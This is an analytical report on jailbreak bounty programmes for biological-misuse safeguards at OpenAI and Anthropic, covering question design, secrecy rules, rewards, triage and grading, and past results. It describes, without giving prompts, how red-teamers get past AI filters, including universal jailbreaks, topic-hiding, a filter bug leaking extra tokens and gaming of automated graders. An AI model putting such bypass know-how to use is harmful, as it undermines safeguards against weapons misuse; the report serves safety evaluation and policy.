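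The number of questions matters because a participant has to get all of them answered. Suppose a jailbreak works on each question with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the participant has one try at each. The chance of clearing ten questions is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and the chance of clearing five is about 33%. Halving the number of questions makes this participant about three times as likely to win with the same jailbreak.

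The rule also hides some near misses. With five questions, the same jailbreak would succeed on at least four 74% of the time. In more than half of those cases, it would fail on exactly one question, and the participant could receive at most a partial award. A jailbreak that reliably gets answers to four out of five dangerous questions could still be very useful to an attacker.

Retries change these figures a great deal because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. OpenAI's public rules set no limit on attempts. The table shows the chance of succeeding on every question in the set if each attempt has an independent 0.8 chance of success and one success per question is enough.

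| Tries allowed per question | Ten questions | Five questions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 11% | 33% |
| Two | 66% | 82% |
| Three | 92% | 96% |

With three tries at each question, the number of questions hardly matters. Retrying helps less if the participant has to answer every question correctly in one run and start again after any failure. Ten such runs would give a 68% chance of at least one complete success with ten questions, and 98% with five.

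In practice, successes on different questions are unlikely to be independent, because the participant uses the same prompt each time against the same model and filters. A prompt that works by hiding the topic of one question from the filter will probably hide the topic of most others. In the extreme case, 80% of jailbreaks would work on every question and 20% on none. The average success rate per question would still be 0.8, but the chance of clearing the set would be 80% whether it contained five questions or ten.

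Questions can also differ in difficulty. If a participant has a 90% chance of success on each of nine questions and a 10% chance on the tenth, they clear the set only about 4% of the time, again assuming independence and one try. The result depends mostly on how well the safeguards block answers to the hardest question. So nobody can tell whether OpenAI's challenge became easier from the change to five questions alone. That depends on which questions OpenAI removed, whether it wrote new ones, and how much stronger the safeguards had become.

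### Why cybersecurity needs a different test

A biology challenge can focus on preventing a written answer. In cybersecurity, the model may do much of the harmful work by searching code for flaws, writing an attack, running it and correcting its mistakes. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help in this domain takes dozens to hundreds of turns. If an attacker needed a separate jailbreak for each turn, the model would perform worse and the cost would rise exponentially. The universal criterion therefore applies in both domains, but a cybersecurity jailbreak has to keep working through a long task.

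OpenAI tests its safeguards with benchmarks such as CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI counts how many tasks an attacker can complete while getting past every safeguard across hundreds of tool calls. In one test, OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found and first ran it with blocking turned off. The model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking turned on, the attack initially succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it succeeded on none.

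Five written questions could not have produced these results. When private red-teamers report a possible cybersecurity jailbreak, OpenAI first checks whether it produces forbidden output on several examples, then tests it on longer tasks. A question set is only the first screen in that process, while in the biological bounty it decides who wins. One reason for the difference is that cybersecurity results are easier to check. A computer can run an attack in an isolated system and record whether it works, but the only direct way to check advice about a dangerous virus would be to follow it in a laboratory.

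The two domains also differ in what counts as forbidden. A cyberattacker can combine steps that are each permissible, spread across several sessions, accounts and products, so OpenAI assesses the risk of whole operations and campaigns. It prioritizes reusable jailbreaks but also tracks task-specific failures that enable an important step towards severe harm. Its published biological threat model has no equivalent statement about task-specific failures, although one would probably be useful given the argument about a single bottleneck.

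Biology may come to need longer tests too. *BioVeil MATRIX*, which covers AI agents that carry out biological research, recommends red-teaming whole workflows as well as individual answers. OpenAI also lists laboratory automation among the bottlenecks for Critical models. If a model could plan experiments, operate equipment and learn from the results, a challenge based on written questions would miss much of the danger.

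### What a narrow scope gains and loses

A narrow scope makes it easier to judge submissions well. A virologist can tell whether an answer about a virus would work but may know nothing about explosives, so a challenge on many subjects needs many kinds of expert. OpenAI gives its private red-teamers separate criteria and grading rubrics for biology and cybersecurity. With a narrow scope, participants also know in advance what they have to achieve.

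A fixed task should also let a developer compare results between models. Outsiders cannot yet do this with OpenAI's public rounds, because OpenAI changed more than the model each time. The second round added the moderation rule, and the third changed the product surface, the number of questions and the subject. If fewer people succeeded in one round than in another, outsiders could not tell whether the safeguards had improved or the task had become harder.

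The main drawback is that people mostly find what their instructions tell them to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much the instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways the instructions varied, including their length, how narrowly they defined the subject, and whether they gave examples or definitions of harm.

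The researchers then ran an experiment with AI attackers. They took five real sets of instructions, including one from Anthropic and one from the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each for three kinds of harm at three levels of precision, producing 45 versions. The attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, improved them with an automated method, and used them against five target models. Another AI model judged the 20,812 of 22,500 results that remained after failed responses were removed.

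In the physical-harm category, the most relevant to biology, attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time when the instructions named only the general subject and 12.5% when they named one specific harm, how to make a particular toxin. The drop was much larger on GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded targets, from 13.9% to 5.3%. The researchers think naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, while vaguer requests can get through. A biological-misuse challenge also directs people towards some of the best-protected subjects, so a low success rate there may be a poor guide to neighbouring subjects with weaker protection.

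More specific instructions did not always reduce attack success. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%, compared with 20.7% for the broadest. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples (21.7%, compared with 14.4% without them) and less often when they defined the harm (15.1%, compared with 18.7% without a definition). The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker because their presence depended on which of the five original templates a version came from, so some other feature of those templates could explain the differences.

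Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a change of target model. They conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is largely a design decision. But their full statistical model, which included the target model, explained only about 10% of the variation in results, so other factors mostly determined whether an individual attack succeeded.

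The experiment had no human participants and no domain devoted to biology, so its percentages do not carry over to the bounties. A skilled person might ignore the suggestions in the instructions and try something else, but in a paid challenge they have little reason to explore beyond the set questions, because the reward depends only on those. The effect on coverage could therefore be stronger than in the simulation, even if the exact wording of the instructions matters less.

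Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions behind it. They recommend describing the instructions along their 13 dimensions when the full text would be dangerous to publish. OpenAI already publishes several of these details, including the subject, the target and the reward. It could also say how many of its threat categories the questions cover, whether it reuses them between rounds and how many attempts it allows, without revealing the questions.

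## Who may take part, and what may they publish?

Very few people outside the developers see the questions in a biological-misuse challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic choose who may take part and require every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both companies have good reasons to keep the questions and any working jailbreaks secret, but those reasons don't explain why OpenAI appears to have published no results from any of its four rounds.

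### How developers choose participants

OpenAI has invited biology red-teamers from a vetted list and has also sought applicants with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. An applicant needs only one of these backgrounds, which is sensible because few people are likely to have both the jailbreaking skill to get past the model's filters and the biology knowledge to tell whether its answers are correct. The first two rounds included a team prize, so they suited groups that combined these skills. In the first round, an applicant's collaborators also had to have ChatGPT accounts and sign the agreement.

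Anthropic ties participation more closely to particular accounts. It sends invitations through HackerOne, and participants must use a HackerOne email alias to open an account on Claude Console, Anthropic's platform for software developers. This presumably helps Anthropic tell authorised attacks from real ones. Participants may use their free copy of the model only for authorised red teaming.

Neither company explains in its public terms how it chooses between applicants or mentions a background check, although the application process may involve more than the terms describe. Anthropic is more open about how it vets customers who want to use its models without the filters. It manually checks whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with Anthropic's policies and how well they protect information.

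Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a developer is turning away its more critical applicants. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) raised this concern in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* about earlier programmes that gave researchers access to AI models. They described a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get access, and warned that people without connections might never receive a reply. Their evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, and they acknowledged that it left out people whom the obstacles had deterred from doing such research. The paper also predates the biology bounties, but a vetted invitation list carries the same risk because the developer chooses who tests its work.

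OpenAI has even more control over its separate network of outside red-teamers. It commissions each exercise and chooses which members take part, and some may work as few as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

### Open and closed rounds

Anthropic has tried both an invited group and an open test, and the open test drew more people in much less time. In the invitation-only bounty of 2024, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype of Anthropic's filters. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the public demo of February 2025 attracted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions in about a week.

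A larger group is likely to try a wider range of attacks. HackerOne says the variety of techniques used in the demo, including those of people who won nothing, helped strengthen Claude's protections.

An open test also lets outsiders criticise its design. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the demo's first question. He was disappointed that the earlier bounty's goal had been a single universal jailbreak, which left out partial ones. Outsiders can make the same complaint about OpenAI's challenge, but they can't check whether its questions are good.

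In an open test, the developer has little control over who receives a dangerous answer if the safeguards fail. An open challenge on contagious viruses would be riskier than Anthropic's demo on chemical weapons. Publishing the questions makes them less useful for later tests, since a developer could train its filters to block those questions without improving protection more generally.

Closed rounds are also easier to manage. Anthropic (2025) restricted its May 2025 round to invited participants so that it could give them timely feedback. A participant who quickly learns why a jailbreak fell short can improve it.

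One month before the GPT-5.5 biology round, OpenAI launched a public bounty for ways of getting sensitive user data out of ChatGPT, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. OpenAI therefore more likely restricts the biology bounty because of its subject than because it is generally reluctant to let the public attack ChatGPT.

### What participants must keep secret

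OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for its first three rounds covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. This bars participants from publishing a successful jailbreak, and apparently also from reporting that they tried for weeks and failed. OpenAI still requires an agreement in its standing programme, but the public announcement doesn't list what the agreement covers. None of the announcements gives an end date for the obligation.

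Anthropic's public terms are more detailed. Participants may disclose that the programme exists and that they were selected for it. Without express permission, they may not disclose:

- any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed
- the test questions
- details of the filters or the models under test
- who else took part
- anything else about the programme

Anthropic may use, share or publish participants' submissions indefinitely in its safety research, model development and related work.

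Anthropic is less strict about software flaws. CyberScoop reports that the company supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Researchers who find a biological jailbreak, however, may never be able to describe it publicly.

### The case for secrecy

Developers treat jailbreaks differently in part because jailbreaks can be information hazards. An attacker can use a working prompt immediately, and the answers it produces may themselves be dangerous. Even the questions could help an attacker by showing what kinds of assistance a developer thinks attackers need.

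The best argument for Anthropic's rule on resolved jailbreaks is that a jailbreak may still be dangerous after a company blocks it on one model. It may still work on a competitor's model or on a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and an attacker may be able to adapt it to get past the fix. By contrast, once a company repairs a faulty server, the old attack no longer works on it.

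However, non-disclosure agreements bind only the people who sign them. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks, so it evidently expects some to circulate regardless of what its participants do. One aim of its bounty is to give people a legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

The industry has proposed a middle course. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts information from red-teaming exercises, uplift studies and question tests by who should see it. The brief is based on expert discussions and preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies.

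| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Broad methods, participants' expertise, models tested, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including government agencies, other AI developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
| 3 | Those responsible for the safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific vulnerabilities, private question sets |

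The Forum is concerned about attention hazards as well as information hazards. A report poses an attention hazard when it contains no dangerous detail but alerts people to a way of causing harm. The tier can therefore depend on the result. A developer would normally publish its main findings, but the Forum recommends withholding a finding that points to an exploitable weakness until the weakness is fixed. Specific vulnerabilities can also go to a wider audience after a fix or a preset period (the Forum's example is 12 months).

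A developer that applied these tiers to a bounty would keep the questions and working prompts private. It would publish the number of participants and their expertise, and would report the number of successes once it had dealt with them. Anthropic's indefinite ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks is stricter than this, and OpenAI's apparent silence about results is more restrictive still.

### The case against secrecy

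When findings are kept secret, outsiders have to take the developer's word for what it has fixed. If a company says it has fixed a jailbreak, nobody else can try the original attack to see whether it now fails, or try slight variations to see whether the fix is narrow. A participant who finds that the same prompt works on a competitor's model can't share it without permission. Academic researchers can't build on an unpublished method, so several of them may spend months rediscovering it.

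Longpre and colleagues described similar problems in 2024, before the biology bounties existed. AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the work needed to find flaws, and researchers feared losing their accounts or being sued. Some shared results only with close contacts, which made the research harder to reproduce and could delay warnings. Longpre and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over research in the public interest.

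"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that companies make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed disclosure rules. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

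The proposal would have required researchers to report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publication would break the law. The proposal and the Forum's position therefore both call for delaying publication in some cases, but differ on how long.

The technical safe harbour is hard to apply to biology because an attacker could claim to be a researcher, and a later review can't take back a dangerous answer. Advance approval by a university suits biology better, especially as Longpre and colleagues would hold each institution responsible for misuse through its access. The developer would also no longer be the only one choosing its testers.

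After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages bug bounties and protections for security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research.

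Paid programmes came next. By August 2024, Anthropic was already rewarding people who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output, through an invitation-only programme. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) therefore slightly overstated the lack of such programmes when it reported that month that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers for these findings.

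On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) launched a standard safe harbour for AI research that explicitly covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does. HackerOne says it followed recommendations including those in the Klyman memo and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors that called for stronger arrangements for outsiders to disclose AI flaws. HackerOne also recommends that companies not decide alone what counts as good faith and not withdraw protection retroactively.

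Adoption is voluntary, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded when CyberScoop asked for comment. Even if both adopted it, it would probably have little effect on their biology bounties. Accepted participants already have permission to attack the model, and protection from lawsuits over that work would not release them from an agreement not to publish it. Researchers who find a biological jailbreak without having joined a programme would probably benefit most.

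### Are the rewards large enough?

Participants in the 2024 bounty spent an average of about 16 hours each, which gives a rough idea of the effort involved. If one of them had won the top reward of $15,000, it would have come to at most $5 for each hour the whole group worked. OpenAI's current $50,000 reward would come to about $17 an hour for the same total hours. Few specialists would accept either rate as a wage, though many probably take part out of curiosity or concern.

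An individual's decision to take part depends mostly on their chance of winning. A consultant who charges $100 an hour and expects the search to take 100 hours needs at least a 20% chance of winning the full $50,000 to break even. OpenAI's smaller, discretionary awards do little to change this calculation.

OpenAI offers more for the worst software flaws than for a universal biological jailbreak. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company set base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. A universal biological jailbreak pays more than most critical software flaws, but half the maximum base reward for an exceptional one. Security researchers can also earn bonuses for well-documented reports and for loyalty. OpenAI has published reward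 ranges for medium-severity software flaws, but has none for the nearest equivalent in biology, a jailbreak that answers some of the questions.

A reward is large enough if it attracts people who can find the important weaknesses and gives them a reason to report them, even if it isn't proportional to the possible harm. OpenAI hasn't published how many people apply or how long they work, so outsiders can't judge whether $50,000 is enough. OpenAI gave no reason for doubling the reward in July 2026, but the increase suggests that it wanted more or better attempts.

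Secrecy also lowers the value of taking part. Security researchers and academics build their careers on published findings, and participants in these programmes may have little besides the money to show for months of work. A developer that forbids publication should therefore expect to pay more than one that allows it. Letting participants describe a jailbreak in general terms after it is fixed might attract some researchers and cost less than a larger prize.

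### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about their safeguards. OpenAI's system cards include test scores, the results of automated attacks and some findings from private red teams. Anthropic's report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4 covers filters, monitoring, the bug bounty and the company's response to new jailbreaks. OpenAI's reporting on its bounties is less complete.

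| Information | OpenAI's biology bounties | Anthropic's bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Number of participants | Not published | 183 in the 2024 round; 339 in the open demo |
| Effort | Not published | Over 3,000 hours in 2024; over 300,000 chats in the demo |
| Number of successes | Not published | Published for both of those rounds |
| Questions | Number and subject only, for the first three rounds | Shown to participants in the demo; secret in the standing programme |
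| Successful methods | Not published | Broad types only, for the demo |

OpenAI does not appear to have published an outcome for the ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 rounds, or for its standing programme. Outsiders therefore don't know whether anyone has won the full reward. If nobody has, they also don't know how many skilled people tried.

Information hazards don't explain this well. An attacker couldn't use a count of participants. A count of successes might draw attention to a vulnerable model, but OpenAI could publish it after fixing the problem, and testing in the first two rounds began more than a year ago. The company has also published more revealing figures elsewhere, such as how often its safeguards missed key prompts in tests for a future Critical model.

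Developers could also commit to publication before they know the result. Anthropic did this for its open demo, promising to share the results in an update, according to The Decoder (2025). Such a promise makes it harder for a company to publicise only the rounds that nobody won.

Developers already have a reporting checklist, STREAM, for biological and chemical question tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent model reports with it and argues that fuller reporting would let more experts suggest improvements, particularly when developers have to test a model quickly before release. A similar checklist for bounties could cover how many people took part, their expertise, the hours they worked, how many full and partial successes they had, and whether the developer had fixed the weakness behind each success.

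## How is a submission judged and triaged?

A developer that receives a jailbreak has to confirm that it works, decide how dangerous it is, and fix the most urgent weaknesses first. Security teams call this process triage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published its full procedure for biological jailbreaks, but their documents describe or imply the steps below.

| Step | What reviewers have to decide |
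|---|---|
| Receipt | Is the report complete and in scope? |
| Reproduction | Does the attack work when someone else tries it? |
| Grading | Does each answer contain enough dangerous detail? |
| Universality | On how many questions does the same attack work? |
| Severity | How much would it help a real attacker? |
| Duplicate check | Has someone already reported this weakness? |
| Routing | Which team can fix it? |
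| Retest | Does the attack now fail? |
| Payment | How much has the participant earned? |

The order can vary. A reviewer who recognises a duplicate immediately has little reason to grade it.

### Receiving and reproducing a report

Accepted participants in Anthropic's standing programme can submit a report through HackerOne at any time. In rounds that Anthropic described in January 2026, participants also had to document how they developed the attack and estimate how long it took. Anthropic gave them retired questions and the grading criteria, and found that this improved the submissions and made them easier to review. Some reports fail an initial check. In its analysis of the 2024 bounty, Anthropic excluded 28 as not applicable.

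The reviewer then runs the attack again. Because a model's answers vary between attempts, a single run can't show that an attack is reliable or that the report was false. Reliability matters because, as Anthropic points out, novices usually can't check scientific claims for themselves.

Reproducing an attack can also reveal an unexpected cause. One report in the 2024 bounty looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error. The filter had flagged the harmful text, but the software around it let participants see up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) before stopping the answer.

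### Grading an answer without spreading it

Judging whether an answer about a dangerous pathogen would be useful takes expertise, and a reference answer written for comparison is itself dangerous. One approach is for specialists to write a rubric, a list of points that a useful answer should contain, and mark each submission against it. This is probably the most reliable method, but specialists are scarce and would have to read a lot of harmful text.

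Anthropic automated most of this work for its 2024 bounty and explained the method in its 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers:

1. A helpful-only model answered each question five times.
2. A language model picked out the key phrases in each answer and grouped them by topic, usually into 8 to 18 topics.
3. Anthropic merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping the phrases that the answers had in common.
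4. A grading model counted how many of the rubric's topics appeared in the participant's answer.
5. The answer passed if it covered at least half as many topics as the helpful-only answers did on average.

The pass mark is half the average number of rubric topics that the helpful-only answers cover, rounded up. These answers typically cover about two-thirds of the combined rubric. For a 12-topic rubric, that would be about 8 topics, so an answer could pass by covering 4, or a third of the rubric.

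Automated grading reduces the number of people who have to read dangerous answers. Anthropic also chose questions that it did not consider information hazards. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, but did not see the scores.

The main weakness of this method is that it rewards answers for resembling the helpful-only model's, whether or not those answers are correct. If that model makes the same mistake in all five answers, the mistake may enter the rubric, and participants would then earn credit for repeating it. Specialists could catch such errors by checking the rubrics and a sample of the grades.

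Participants also exploited the grading. Many of the highest-scoring reports in 2024 relied on milder versions of the question or on very long answers, which collected points through volume. Anthropic considered many of these answers much less useful than their scores indicated, and concluded that the evaluation, rather than the filters, appeared to be the weakest part of the system. In separate automated tests, it added a final step in which a model judged whether the answer addressed the original harmful question. Anthropic's staff reviewed the results by hand and found that this step reduced the number of harmless answers marked as harmful.

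### How the pass mark changes the count

In the 2024 bounty, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions with half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers. When Anthropic required as much detail as that model gave, no report answered more than five.

Requiring answers to more questions has a similar effect. In later testing, Anthropic counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at half detail. Participants found 13 such attacks on an older version of the filters, but only four got answers to all eight questions.

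Pass marks can also be stricter for some questions than for others. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists the pass marks for the public demo on chemical weapons. On the sixth question, participants needed 4 points, which was 42% of the helpful-only model's average score of 9.6. On the second question, they also needed 4 points, but this was 91% of the model's average of 4.4. Successful answers to the second question averaged 4.8, slightly more than the helpful-only model's average. On most questions, successful answers averaged only just above the pass mark. Anthropic thinks this is largely because participants moved on as soon as they passed, so these scores may understate what the attacks could have extracted.

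The choice of grading model can matter even more. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026), a study of jailbreak evaluations in general, used 3,600 model responses and changed only the grader. On one set of 900 responses, small graders with 8 or 9 billion parameters reported that 1.0% complied with the harmful request, against a comparison figure of 24.8%. On another set, they reported no compliance at all. These graders had classed compliant answers as evasive, so a developer relying on one could wrongly conclude that its safeguards worked. Size alone did not explain the errors, since two models with a different architecture did not fit the pattern.

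Even with the same grader, decisions about how to apply the rubric raised the share of responses counted as non-refusals by 16.3 percentage points. The study recommends that researchers publish their rubrics word for word. The developer of a biology challenge can't safely do that, because the rubric would reveal much of the answer, but could still publish the pass mark and name the grading model.

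### How severe is a working jailbreak?

Severity depends first on how many questions an attack works on and how good the answers are. Anthropic's rewards reflect both. The company has raised payments for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that answer fewer questions. The rubric for its standing programme covers accuracy and detail.

The skill and time an attack requires are harder to interpret. Participants usually report their own hours, and an attack that took an expert 50 hours to find may take someone else only minutes to copy. Reviewers therefore need to assess the difficulty of finding an attack separately from the difficulty of using it.

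Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks scores the two separately. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported in July that the scale is meant to help companies and governments discuss the risks. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, each several times more serious than the one below. The combined score on the scale's four criteria sets a minimum level. Anthropic may raise that level, for example if it has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, scoring stops at level 0.

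Neither company appears to have published an equivalent scale for biology. Adapting this one would require choosing a baseline. Anthropic compares a cybersecurity jailbreak with the tools available at the time, and by that standard a biological jailbreak could fall to level 0 because a competitor's poorly protected model gave the same help. OpenAI's High threshold avoids this problem by using a fixed 2021 baseline. A moving baseline is useful for deciding which repair matters most today, but it could lead every developer to excuse its own weaknesses because other developers have similar ones.

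Reviewers also need to know whether the model stays competent under the attack. They can test this by applying the jailbreak to ordinary science questions with known answers. On one such test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks. However, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the most capable models keep most of their competence when jailbroken. The paper recommended that developers not count on lost competence when arguing that a model is safe.

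### Testing a jailbreak over a longer task

Testing a jailbreak on a few questions can't show whether it would remain useful throughout a long project. So when private red-teamers report one, OpenAI tests it quickly on several examples, then runs longer evaluations. The only two longer evaluations it names, CyberGym and ExploitBench, are for cybersecurity, not biology.

An uplift trial could fill this gap. In 2025, Anthropic reported preliminary results from one that tested a newly discovered jailbreak developed by an expert red-teamer. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. They were split equally into three groups:

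- one with only internet search tools
- one with a helpful-only model
- one with a safeguarded model and a tool that applied the jailbreak

People with extensive biosecurity experience graded the plans against a rubric prepared in advance. Participants who used the jailbroken model did about as well as those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those who used the helpful-only model did significantly better than both other groups. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak made the model much less capable, but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do so.

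Anthropic confirmed that participants could use the tool to get answers relevant to virology, so the jailbreak got past the safeguards. But the trial found that those answers did not measurably improve the finished plans, which a question-and-answer test could have missed.

The small groups limit the evidence. With eight people in each, a standard statistical test would reliably detect only a difference of about one and a half standard deviations, so the trial might have missed a smaller benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also delayed access to the models and the tool. Anthropic gave the jailbreak group a third day to compensate, but the disruption may still have affected their work. The trial covered only novices writing plans, not trained biologists or laboratory work. A more capable model might lose less competence under the same attack.

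A trial like this takes too many people and too much time to repeat for every report. It makes the most sense when a jailbreak passes the question test but its practical value is unclear.

### From duplicate check to payment

Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, though its public terms don't define "novel". Prompts that look very different may exploit the same weakness, so reviewers can't identify duplicates by wording alone. One practical check is whether the fix for the first attack also stops the second. Duplicates are useful evidence even when they earn no payment, because a weakness that several participants find independently is one an attacker could probably find too. Reviewers should consider raising the severity of such a weakness.

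The report then goes to the team that can fix the problem. A prompt that gets past the filters would go to the people who train them, while software engineers would handle an error like the one that let participants see text after the filter had flagged it.

Anthropic decides how and how quickly to respond to a jailbreak by considering whether it is public, how broad it is, how well it preserves the model's abilities, what resources each repair needs, and how the repair would affect legitimate users. Anthropic can often adjust its filters within 1 to 10 days, but fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. Public availability can reasonably outweigh quality, because attackers may already be using a mediocre jailbreak from a public forum, while a developer has some time to address an excellent one known only to a participant bound by a non-disclosure agreement.

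OpenAI retests reported jailbreaks after trying to fix them. Repeating the original prompt isn't enough, because the fix may block little more than that exact wording. When the UK's AI Security Institute reported cybersecurity jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to fix each one, but the institute expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. A thorough retest would therefore include variants of the attack. It would also include legitimate requests, to check that the fix hadn't made the model refuse more of them.

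Payment rules affect what participants submit. In 2024, participants qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of the helpful-only model's answer, so they had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic acknowledged that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. It later added a bonus that multiplies the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer with at least 75% of the helpful-only model's detail. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies in its standing programme, and its public terms include no appeal process.

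### An invented example: which jailbreak comes first?

Suppose a developer receives two novel jailbreaks on the same day, neither public. Its challenge has eight questions, and the helpful-only model covers an average of eight rubric topics per question. An answer that covers four topics passes, and one that covers six is a strong pass.

Submission A gets vague answers to all eight questions. It scores four topics on six of the questions and three on the other two. Submission B gets nothing on six questions but scores all eight topics on the remaining two, which concern the same difficult stage of laboratory work.

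| | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Strong passes | 0 | 2 |
| Total topics covered | 30 | 16 |
| Score on an ordinary science test (normally 75%) | 40% | 74% |
| Time to find | 40 hours | 3 hours |
| Specialist's assessment | Mostly textbook facts | Accurate help with a likely bottleneck |

The developer should fix submission B before submission A. B gives accurate help with a problem that could stop an attacker, took only three hours to find, and leaves the model almost fully competent. A's answers add little to what is in a textbook, and a novice would still not know what to do next. A looks worse if the developer counts passes or topics, and with more than five passes it would even meet Anthropic's definition of a high-risk vulnerability.

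The best argument for fixing A first is that a novice would probably need help at many stages, and B helps at only one. Anthropic considers attacks that require sustained guidance more likely than attacks that require only a little, and acknowledges that its protection against the second kind is weaker. But answers that cover many stages help an attacker only if they are useful, and the specialist found little of use in A's answers.

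The developer should still check whether A's answers improve with repeated attempts or a more capable model. If most of them reached six topics and the specialist found them accurate, A would become more urgent to fix than B, because it could help a novice through several stages. As submitted, A would probably earn the larger reward on a scale that favours universal jailbreaks, even though B needs fixing first.

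## What have the challenges and expert red teams found?

Skilled attackers with enough time and access have found universal jailbreaks in most of the protected models whose test results are public. An expert now needs hours to get past the best biological safeguards, whereas some earlier ones took minutes. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's challenges and from government and private red teams. OpenAI's bounties still have no known outcome, and the company has released fewer biological results for its 2026 models than for its 2025 models.

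### Anthropic's prototype and public demo

In Anthropic's 2024 bounty, none of the 183 active participants found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, despite an estimated 3,000 or more hours of work. The closest attempts got answers to more than six questions, but with only half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The prototype filters were impractical because they refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing power to run. Anthropic then built a lighter version and tested it against 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The new filters cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

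In a demo that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could attack a model protected by these newer filters. The demo had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

Anthropic judged that only one of the four, a two-person team, used a universal jailbreak. Another participant's jailbreak was borderline because they had to supply parts of the last answer themselves and rework the attack for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

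Anthropic had promised $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first full pass, and different participants won the two prizes. It also decided to pay the other two successful participants, which brought the total to $55,000, or about $15 per hour of participants' work. HackerOne reports the same total and four results, but it describes the questions as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. Anthropic, which ran the demo, says they concerned chemical weapons. The demo is therefore good evidence about the filtering method but only indirect evidence about how well it works on biology.

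Anthropic's count of 339 participants probably leaves out people who tried but never passed a question, because its chart also shows 339 people passing the first one. The automated grader also made mistakes. It refused to mark about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that correcting these faults would have changed 0.26% of the grader's decisions. Anthropic re-marked the work of two people who had stopped at the last question, and the number of full passes stayed at four.

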